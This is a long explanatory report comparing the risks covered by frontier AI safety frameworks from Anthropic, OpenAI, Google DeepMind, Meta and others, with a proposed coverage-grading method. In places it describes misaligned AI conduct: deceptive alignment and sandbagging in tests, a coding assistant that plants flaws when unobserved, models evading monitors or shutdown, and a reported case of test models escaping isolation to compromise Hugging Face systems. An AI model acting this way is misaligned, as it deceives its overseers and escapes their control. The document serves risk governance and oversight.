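# Which risks frontier AI safety frameworks cover, and why coverage differs between developers

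## What frontier safety frameworks are and what they list

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe harms it watches for in its most capable models, and what it will do if a model comes close to causing one. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, describes such frameworks as protocols that usually consist of "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to taking a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

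Frontier safety frameworks mostly cover extreme harms. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work. A company may therefore still work on a risk that its framework omits, but without a public promise that outsiders can check.

### From a named harm to a response

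To write a framework, a developer starts with a harm, such as a deliberately caused epidemic. The developer then writes a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI system could help cause that harm, for instance by giving someone with little training advice that previously only an expert could give. Next, the developer sets a threshold, which describes how capable a model must be before that account becomes realistic, and tests its models against it. A model that reaches the threshold triggers a response, which may be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model), filters and monitoring on its use, a delayed release, or a halt to training.

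Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks often depend on uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm compared with a stated baseline. Anthropic's 2023 baseline was what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The company excluded rival language models because otherwise one developer's dangerous release would make the next developer's look acceptable.

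Anthropic's 2023 rule on self-replication addressed the risk that a model would gather resources, survive on computers outside its developer's control and avoid shutdown. Anthropic drafted five sample test tasks, simpler than full replication, that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic promised to test every three months and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests so that a model would meet the threshold early, with a sixfold margin, and would not reach the dangerous level of ability between two rounds of testing. If a model met the threshold before the corresponding security was in place, Anthropic would pause training.

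Other developers chose different testing intervals. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, while Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

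### Harm through people and harm from the model itself

Frameworks sort severe harms into risk domains. In some of these a person means harm and the model is the tool.

The most widely listed risk is that a model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that would otherwise be beyond them. For example, a model could give expert advice to a malicious student who knows only basic biology. Some developers list only biological and chemical weapons. The next most common risk is offensive cyber capability, which means that a model can automate attacks on computer systems or make attackers much better at them. A petty criminal could use such a model to shut down a hospital's network. Harmful manipulation is listed less often. It means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm, such as misleading voters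 across a country through personally tailored conversations.

Other domains cover harm that can occur without anyone misusing the model. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it named both deliberate misuse and models that cause destruction by acting on their own "in ways contrary to the intent of their designers".

Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long, complex tasks without human help. Customers pay for this ability, and it is harmless in an agent that books travel, but developers list it because it would also let a model rent servers, run copies of itself and earn the money to keep them going. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as its overseers wish while pursuing other goals. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software when it detects a test and plant flaws when it does not. Loss of control, the broadest of these domains, means that people can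 no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, for example because a group of agents keeps restarting the ones that staff switch off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real but much milder case, in which models under test got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, without having been told to target them.

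Automated AI research doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups. The term covers AI systems that do, or greatly speed up, the work of improving AI, including, at the extreme, a model that trains its own successor. The usual concern is that progress could accelerate dramatically and might slip out of human control (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In Google DeepMind's first framework, the concern was instead that malicious actors would get hold of such a model and use it to build powerful systems of their own.

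The distinction between misuse and a model's own conduct matters because the two call for different tests and safeguards. To judge misuse, testers try to draw out everything a model can do, which is already hard. But a deceptively aligned model might perform badly, or behave well, because it has noticed the test. Anthropic raised this problem in 2023, when it warned that a misaligned model more capable than any of that time could conceal its abilities. The safeguards differ too, since blocking a malicious customer's account does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

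### The first three frameworks

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew on its advice and published the first policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

| First version | Date | Domains listed | Filed elsewhere or left for later |
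|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Misuse (CBRN and cyber); autonomy and replication | Autonomous AI research, as an early guess for a higher level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Deception tests under persuasion; replication and AI research under autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D | Misaligned AI; chemical, radiological and nuclear risks |

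All three companies listed autonomy, but only Anthropic and OpenAI included a model's own conduct as a risk, a difference that the headings alone don't show. Anthropic wrote that autonomous models could cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". Google DeepMind defined the domain as misuse of models with a large capacity for independent action, and left misaligned AI to future work. OpenAI listed autonomy both because it would let people carry out misuse at scale and because a model would need it to copy itself out of the company or improve itself.

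### From three documents to twelve

Four days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, sixteen companies promised to publish their own by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they voluntarily agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text doesn't say which severe risks a framework must cover, or give any examples. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds of their own, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with biological and chemical weapons as an example. Each company could draw up its own list of risks, and much of the variation between frameworks stems from that freedom.

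Four more companies joined later. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, and the number was still twelve in the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides the first three, they came from:

- Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company;
- the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, which sells to businesses;
- Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

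That left eight of the twenty signatories. Six had published nothing when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, among them Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

METR's December table lists biological or chemical weapons for eleven of the twelve companies and automated AI research for six. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI have an entry that mentions loss of control or misalignment.

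Developers revise these lists. The March edition of METR's survey, which covers the same twelve companies, lists persuasion under OpenAI but has no manipulation entry for Google DeepMind. By December, OpenAI's version 2 had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, the latest in METR's *Published company policies*. Whether a developer covers a risk, such as OpenAI and persuasion, therefore depends on the document, version and date.

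### Leading and second-tier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading developers in this comparison because their frameworks came first and METR drew its original list of common elements from them. The other nine, including Microsoft and Amazon, are second-tier. That label describes the standing of their frameworks, not the size of the companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, but G42 (24) and Meta (21) both scored higher than Google DeepMind (20). G42's score calls for some caution because the scorers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework. Meta's is harder to dismiss, because Meta had set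 out concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later. The scores cover only what companies commit to in their frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also counts research and published test results, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

The gap had not widened by mid-2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts graded nine companies, giving Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-minus. Meta had also joined the three leading developers in the pilot reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed misalignment risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Developers below the second tier have no framework, and in July 2026 the institute put DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in that group.

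### What a comparison has to ask

Careful readers disagree about which risks a framework lists. METR counts two domains in G42's framework, biological threats and offensive cyber. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a third entry for the same framework, autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

A framework can cover some of the risks it names more fully than others. Anthropic's first policy named both self-replication and cyber misuse. It had sample tasks and a pass mark for self-replication, but for cyber misuse it had a plan to work with experts on threat models and tests. Marking both simply as covered would hide this difference. Some developers also list exploratory domains, which they say they cannot yet measure or assess fully, and these deserve partial credit.

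Developers' practices don't always match their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary report on a model's testing, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, was already testing models in 2024 for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks that its framework did not yet include.

Most of the twelve companies did not explain why they left risks out of their frameworks. A company might have judged that its products cannot cause the harm or that nobody can measure it yet, or it might not have considered the risk, and readers cannot tell which from the omission alone. Cohere did explain why it left out autonomy and self-replication, saying that research on how likely they are to cause real harm is still immature.

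## Choosing the documents and grading how fully a risk is covered

Before asking why a developer left out a risk, a reader has to check that it did. This means finding the version of the framework in force, then deciding how to handle a company with two documents and how much a developer must write about a risk before it counts as covered.

### Finding the version in force

A comparison needs a fixed date because even a minor version update can make substantive changes. Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026, three of which changed a threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the point at which automated research calls for stronger measures, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

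The table is the starting point for a comparison made in December 2026. Its last column shows the latest month for which there is evidence that the document was current. A developer may have issued a newer version since then, so a grader should check the developer's site on the day of grading.

| Developer | Document | Version and date | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | July 2026 |
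| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
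| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No version listed | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | No version listed | December 2025 |
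| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | No version listed | December 2025 |

The nine second-tier entries come from METR's December 2025 survey, which lists their titles without version numbers, so any grade based on it should include the survey's date. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same title, so a citation also needs the developer's name.

The developer's own list of versions is the best place to find the current version of a framework, but saved copies of it go out of date. A copy of Anthropic's policy page last updated on 26 May 2026 ends at version 3.3, and anyone relying on it after 8 July would have graded a superseded policy. News coverage can also miss a new version. Google published version 3.1 of its framework without a press release, unlike earlier versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.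 Google DeepMind's list included the new version.

Automated trackers sometimes report an update when nothing of substance has changed. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records an update on 10 September 2026, but OpenAI only removed a loading indicator from the web page and reformatted the page's title. The framework itself is a separate PDF. A better guide is the changelog that OpenAI promises to publish within 30 days of any material update.

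An older document can also still be in force. The Preparedness Framework is thirteen months older than the Frontier Governance Framework, but the newer document did not replace it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still using the older framework in August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities under that framework.

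### When a developer has two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one setting out the company's own approach and one written to meet new legal requirements. The two list different risks.

The three "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

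The two frameworks also apply to different models. The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

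Anthropic's lists differ more. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. In the GovAI analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund found that the February 2026 rewrite had removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation.

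Those risks appear instead in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published for California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Anthropic describes that document as covering cyber offence, all of CBRN, AI sabotage and loss of control, but doesn't mention automated AI research, which has a threshold in the voluntary policy.

A grader who reads only the voluntary documents can see which risks each company chooses to watch for and trace those choices back to 2023. But that grader would give Anthropic no credit for covering cyberattacks, even though the company has published a commitment to assess them. Reading only the compliance documents makes OpenAI and Anthropic easier to compare, because both wrote them with the same laws in mind. SB 53 also gives the promises in these documents legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the grader would miss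 anything a company promises beyond what the law requires, including OpenAI's safeguards during development.

Treating the pair as a single text is enough to show whether the company has made any public promise about a risk. But a grader could then combine a threshold from one document with a response from the other, and credit the company with a complete commitment that it never made. The documents also define severe harm differently. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy addresses harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

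The fairest method is to grade each document separately, report both grades, and use the higher one as the developer's overall grade, naming its source. One document may supply a part the other lacks only if the developer explicitly links them for that purpose.

Some GovAI staff think the companies should not have created this problem. The post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that separate compliance frameworks were not necessary, refers readers to an earlier post for the argument, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document. It also finds that the new version makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its legal obligations, which gives this view some support. A single document also gives outsiders one list of risks, with one set of definitions and one date.

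The companies defend the split as a way to stay focused. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and not to grow with every new obligation. OpenAI similarly promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A company might also promise more in a document it isn't legally bound to follow. So far, though, the split has made it harder to see what Anthropic covers. Anthropic removed nuclear and cyber risks from its voluntary policy about two months after the compliance framework appeared, and a reader who knows of only one document will misunderstand its coverage of both risks.

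### The coverage grade

The coverage grade runs from 0 to 4 and records how much a developer has committed itself to doing about a particular risk.

| Grade | Label | What the developer has written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Nothing about the risk, or only a reason for leaving it out |
| 1 | Named | The risk is on the list, with no account of how to assess it |
| 2 | Exploratory | The developer is still working out how to assess the risk, or calls its own thresholds exploratory |
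| 3 | Threshold stated | A level of capability or risk that calls for a stronger response |
| 4 | Threshold with test and response | A threshold, a commitment to test models against it, and a measure the developer must take if a model reaches it |

Each risk gets its own grade, even when a framework groups several under one heading. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks therefore need four grades, because a developer may have a detailed threshold for biological weapons and nothing comparable for nuclear ones.

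Harmful manipulation in OpenAI's governance framework clearly gets a 2. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, sets out no capability tiers, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Loss of control is harder to grade. OpenAI describes three tiers in some detail but adds that, apart from risks related to self-improvement, they "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". The exploratory tiers also get a 2, because outsiders can hardly hold a company to a threshold it has called provisional. This is a little harsh on a developer that has published a draft where others have published nothing, and a note beside the grade can record the difference.

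A commitment to evaluate models against the threshold is enough for a 4, even if the developer doesn't name a particular test. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often. Requiring named tests would reward developers for keeping outdated ones.

A response counts towards the grade only if it is the developer's own. Anthropic's current policy lists its plans as a company and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so only the plans count. These plans vary in strength. For models that could help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on the model's use and security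 controls. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it promises to describe the models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its regular Risk Reports. Reporting is useful but does not reduce the risk, so a promise to report does not by itself raise a 3 to a 4.

A high grade means that the commitment is complete, but the threshold may still be too high, and the developer may not have run the tests. The grades are ranks, so averaging them is a mistake. An average of 2 would make a developer with a 4 for biological weapons and a 0 for loss of control look as if it had half covered both.

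### A worked example: OpenAI on nuclear and radiological weapons

In December 2026 the documents to read are version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for its Tracked Categories, which do not include nuclear or radiological weapons. It can therefore score at most 2 for nuclear or radiological risk.

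The governance framework appears to go further. CBRN is one of its four risk categories, and OpenAI defines it to include attacks and accidents of all four kinds. That is enough for a 1. Under the heading OpenAI describes three tiers:

- Tier 1 is a model that offers little beyond public information, or minor help to experts. It is a baseline and not a threshold for concern.
- Tier 2 is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
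- Tier 3 is a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole production process for a biological threat without human intervention.

Nuclear and radiological weapons don't get a grade of 3, although the phrase "novel threat vector" in Tier 3 could be read to include nuclear ones. OpenAI's example of such a vector is a biological agent. In the passages that METR quotes, the Preparedness Framework's two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities are also almost word for word the same as Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI seems to have moved the thresholds from a narrow category to a wider one without extending them.

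Nuclear and radiological risks earn more than a 1 because OpenAI explains why it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It writes that making a nuclear weapon takes extensive classified knowledge as well as fissile material and specialised equipment, and that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI also promises to keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security bodies on how to assess them, so both risks count as exploratory and earn a 2.

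OpenAI's explanation is better for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The need for fissile material and classified weapon designs makes a nuclear bomb hard to build, but OpenAI gives no separate reason for having no radiological threshold. Both risks get a 2 because OpenAI promises further work on both, though that promise is the only basis for the radiological grade.

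The full entry would read: "OpenAI, nuclear and radiological, grade 2, Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026; no threshold in Preparedness Framework version 2; assessed December 2026."

### Errors that change the grade

Two shortcuts would have given very different scores in this example. METR's December 2025 table, compiled before the governance framework existed, lists only biological and chemical risks from the CBRN group for OpenAI, so a reader could score nuclear weapons 0. Someone who saw CBRN in the governance framework's contents and found three tiers beneath it might give a 4, since OpenAI also commits to testing models and withholding any whose remaining risk is too high. That score would treat a mention of nuclear weapons as coverage of them.

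Using an old version can cause an error just as large. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had thresholds for all of CBRN, with required safeguards attached, and would earn a 4 for nuclear weapons, whereas version 3.4 earns a 0. Anthropic's overall grade is still at least 1 because its compliance framework names the risk. Whether the grade should be higher depends on the wording of that framework's tiers.

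Graders also miss risks that a developer has filed under an unexpected heading. OpenAI's governance framework has no category for automated AI research, so a grader reading quickly would record a 0. But the framework covers self-improvement under loss of control, and self-improvement is the only part of that domain whose tiers OpenAI does not call exploratory. Microsoft puts automated AI research under advanced autonomy. Version 3.0 of Google's framework had a separate domain for misalignment, which version 3.1 merged with machine learning R&D. A grader who only counted headings would wrongly conclude that Google had dropped the risk. Before recording a 0, a grader should search each document for descriptions of the harm, such as a model that improves itself or evades its developer's controls.

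## How developers decide which risks to list

A developer's selection criteria are the first place to look for why its framework omits a risk. OpenAI and Meta both publish theirs. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is "net new" if nobody could cause the same outcome without frontier AI, using only older tools such as those of 2021.

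Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four similar criteria. Meta issued it on 7 April 2026 to replace the Frontier AI Framework that METR surveyed in December 2025. Meta's list omits "measurable", but Meta counts a risk as plausible only if it can define at least one "simulatable" threat scenario, a chain of events that testers can imitate to see how much the model contributes. The two lists are related, since OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's first framework, and in this case a second-tier developer influenced a leading one.

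Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why frameworks should cover only some risks. The Forum says many developers already have broader policies for managing AI risks, and a framework adds scrutiny where those policies may be inadequate. It focuses on severe harms that could arrive with too little warning for a developer to react, so it accepts measures as drastic as halting development. It adds that governments generally recognise these risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI.

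| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | A causal pathway to severe harm | A causal pathway with at least one simulatable threat scenario | A credible pathway, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurement | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Only through the simulatable scenario | Not required |
| Scale | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
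| Novelty | Not achievable without frontier AI | Not achievable without general-purpose AI | Greater risk than existing tools create |
| Timing | Harm felt at once, or impossible to remedy | Harm felt at once, or impossible to remedy | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

The criteria differ most on whether a risk must be measurable. A risk that experts consider credible and severe could meet the Forum's criteria but fail OpenAI's and Meta's because nobody knows how to test for it.

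Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes a method for finding risks rather than a checklist. According to the passage quoted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the company looks for the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. It then sets a threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Deciding which paths are "main" and "foreseeable" takes judgement, and outsiders have no separate criteria for checking an omission.

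### Three risks, criterion by criterion

Biological weapons meet all of OpenAI's and Meta's criteria, though they meet some criteria more easily than others. The route to harm is easy to describe, since a model could help a novice make a known weapon. OpenAI measures this with tests that experts wrote for each stage of creating a biological threat. Meta's options include uplift studies, which compare people with access to the model to people with only existing resources. The harm is also severe enough to meet the criteria, since OpenAI warns that a new agent of the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths.

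A biological attack is less obviously a new outcome, since states built biological weapons long before AI. It still meets the novelty criterion because both companies also count an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach for that kind of attacker, at that scale or at that cost. Whether it meets the timing criterion is also less clear, because an epidemic takes weeks to spread and so is not instantaneous, but OpenAI believes society would have few defences against a new agent.

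Whether a risk counts as net new depends on the baseline, as uplift does. If developers compare each new release with rival models, it may add too little risk to count as net new, even as the total risk keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". OpenAI and Meta avoid it when choosing which risks to list, because both compare against a world without such AI.

Slow erosion of human control is a harder case. Meta describes a scenario in which organisations build AI into more of their operations, the systems produce more than people can review, and staff who rely on AI for supervision lose the skills to do it themselves. Eventually, nobody can step in effectively when a system malfunctions.

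Growing dependence on AI over years is a causal pathway to harm, but testers cannot easily simulate it by examining one model. Meta keeps this risk off its main list because it considers the available evaluation methods too immature. OpenAI does not list the risk at all, and its "measurable" criterion would also exclude it, because a test of a model's abilities reveals little about how far people have come to depend on it.

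Loss of control clearly meets the novelty criterion, but the other criteria are more open to disagreement. Its severity depends on what happens next, since losing control does not itself kill anyone. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, and someone who rejects that assumption could also exclude the risk on severity. Under the timing criterion as written, a gradual harm can still qualify if it is irremediable. A company can retrain its staff if it notices the problem early, but it may be unable to recover if it notices late. Meta nevertheless gives harms that "unfold gradually" as an example of what its criteria may exclude, without an exception for those that nobody could reverse.

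A developer can sometimes make a risk meet the criteria for listing by defining the outcome differently. Meta put other loss-of-control risks on its main list by focusing on the failure of a particular control, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation, rather than on the catastrophe that might follow. Testers can measure whether a model evades a monitor even if they cannot simulate the consequences.

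Biased hiring decisions are the easiest of these risks to measure, because a tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. But bias doesn't meet the severity criterion, because lost jobs and wages at one employer are far less severe than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's "catastrophic" criterion excludes it too. Bias also doesn't meet the novelty criterion, since employers discriminated long before AI, and it probably doesn't meet the timing criterion, since an employer can correct the tool and compensate the applicants.

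Even this result involves some judgement. If thousands of employers used the same biased model, the total lost wages could be very large. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify whether to combine such losses when assessing severity, while the severity definition in its governance framework refers to a single incident. Someone could also argue that discrimination on that scale is a net new risk, for the same reasons that biological weapons qualify as one.

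### A second list for risks that fall short

A risk that fails the criteria can still appear in the framework. OpenAI divides its list into Tracked Categories, which meet all five criteria, and Research Categories, which do not but could contribute to severe harm. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and prepares safeguards for when one crosses a threshold. For a Research Category, it promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

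OpenAI uses the research list partly for risks it does not yet understand well enough to measure. When it split up its model autonomy category in 2025, it began tracking self-improvement, which it considered a distinct risk with its own tests. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list because their threat models were not mature enough. The list also includes abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

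The research list has some practical effect. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches a threshold in any Tracked Category. OpenAI also says that research on a category may lead it to start tracking that risk. But version 2 was still in force in August 2026, so none of the five Research Categories had become a Tracked Category in sixteen months.

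Meta has a comparable group of "emerging" outcomes, which need more threat modelling before it can measure them rigorously. Besides the erosion of human oversight, these include:

- AI that escapes its developer's containment;
- nuclear and radiological weapons, where Meta considers access to materials a bigger obstacle to a nuclear weapon than expert knowledge;
- physical autonomy, meaning AI that controls machines such as drones or power grids.

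Meta has already outlined a test for physical autonomy. If a model cannot complete fairly simple tasks in a simulated environment, such as landing a drone on a particular piece of furniture, Meta may rule out the risk for that model. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for moving an emerging outcome to the main list. The main list has grown, though, to include loss of control, which was not a risk domain in the 2025 version.

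### The dispute over measurability

The worst risks may be among those that nobody can yet measure. Collman and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, criticise five frameworks for concentrating on risks that developers already understand. They reviewed the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which predates the five criteria, but their argument applies directly to any rule that excludes risks nobody can measure.

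They argue that the risks a company can describe are an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of those it faces. Capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses several listed thresholds may also have reached a dangerous level of an ability that nobody thought to list. Their clearest example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which made no commitments on highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not understand the risk well enough. Yet Anthropic also promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. A company could justify leaving out a risk if it had a well-supported estimate that the risk was very low, but not on the grounds that it didn't understand the risk.

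Collman and colleagues contrast this approach with industries that assume they have missed some risks. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses to find risks they had failed to document, so that managers can plan for them or explicitly accept them. Nuclear plants have enough redundant protection that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues want AI developers to estimate their total risk in the same way, including the risk from dangers they have not thought of.

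The comparison with nuclear engineering is more convincing for safeguards than for numerical risk estimates. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on recorded component failure rates, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that estimates for frontier AI usually come from expert opinion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier AI practices often depart from established risk management, but also that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Collman and colleagues accept that early figures may be guesses, but want developers to publish them anyway so that others can challenge the reasoning.

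The main reply is that developers cannot be held to a threshold that nobody can test. Suppose a company promised to stop work if its models began to erode human control. Without an agreed measurement, the company could always deny that this had happened, and no outsider could prove otherwise. The Forum similarly argues that "if-then" thresholds give developers a concrete trigger and help them avoid applying safeguards too early or too late.

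OpenAI's experience with its Astra model supports this reply. The company's cyber threshold was specific enough for it to announce in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI had already acted when it only suspected this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had begun monitoring all use of Astra with tools and had paused many Astra projects until they could meet stricter security requirements.

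The same announcement also partly supports the critics. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra's abilities. It disclosed that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving some runs with tools unmonitored, and concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Wider monitoring and stronger isolation can protect against dangers that nobody has listed, much as redundancy does in a nuclear plant. Developers therefore have good reason not to set a threshold for a risk they can't test for, but the lack of a test doesn't justify going without safeguards.

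Meta admits that it cannot anticipate every threat scenario. Its highest risk level can apply to a model that introduces catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate. In that case, development may continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level. But this provision applies to models that uniquely enable a threat scenario, so it is unclear how Meta would apply it to a danger for which it has no scenario.

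OpenAI has since proposed something closer to what the critics want. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under this proposal, a developer would have to justify continuing even if its model had reached no listed threshold. For now OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and it expects to have difficulty matching the rigour of those industries because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

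## Risks that the law puts on the list

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, both name severe risks that developers have to address regardless of their own criteria. Both texts cover weapons and loss of control. They differ most on harmful manipulation, which only the EU text includes, and on cyberattacks in which people direct the model.

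### The EU's four risks

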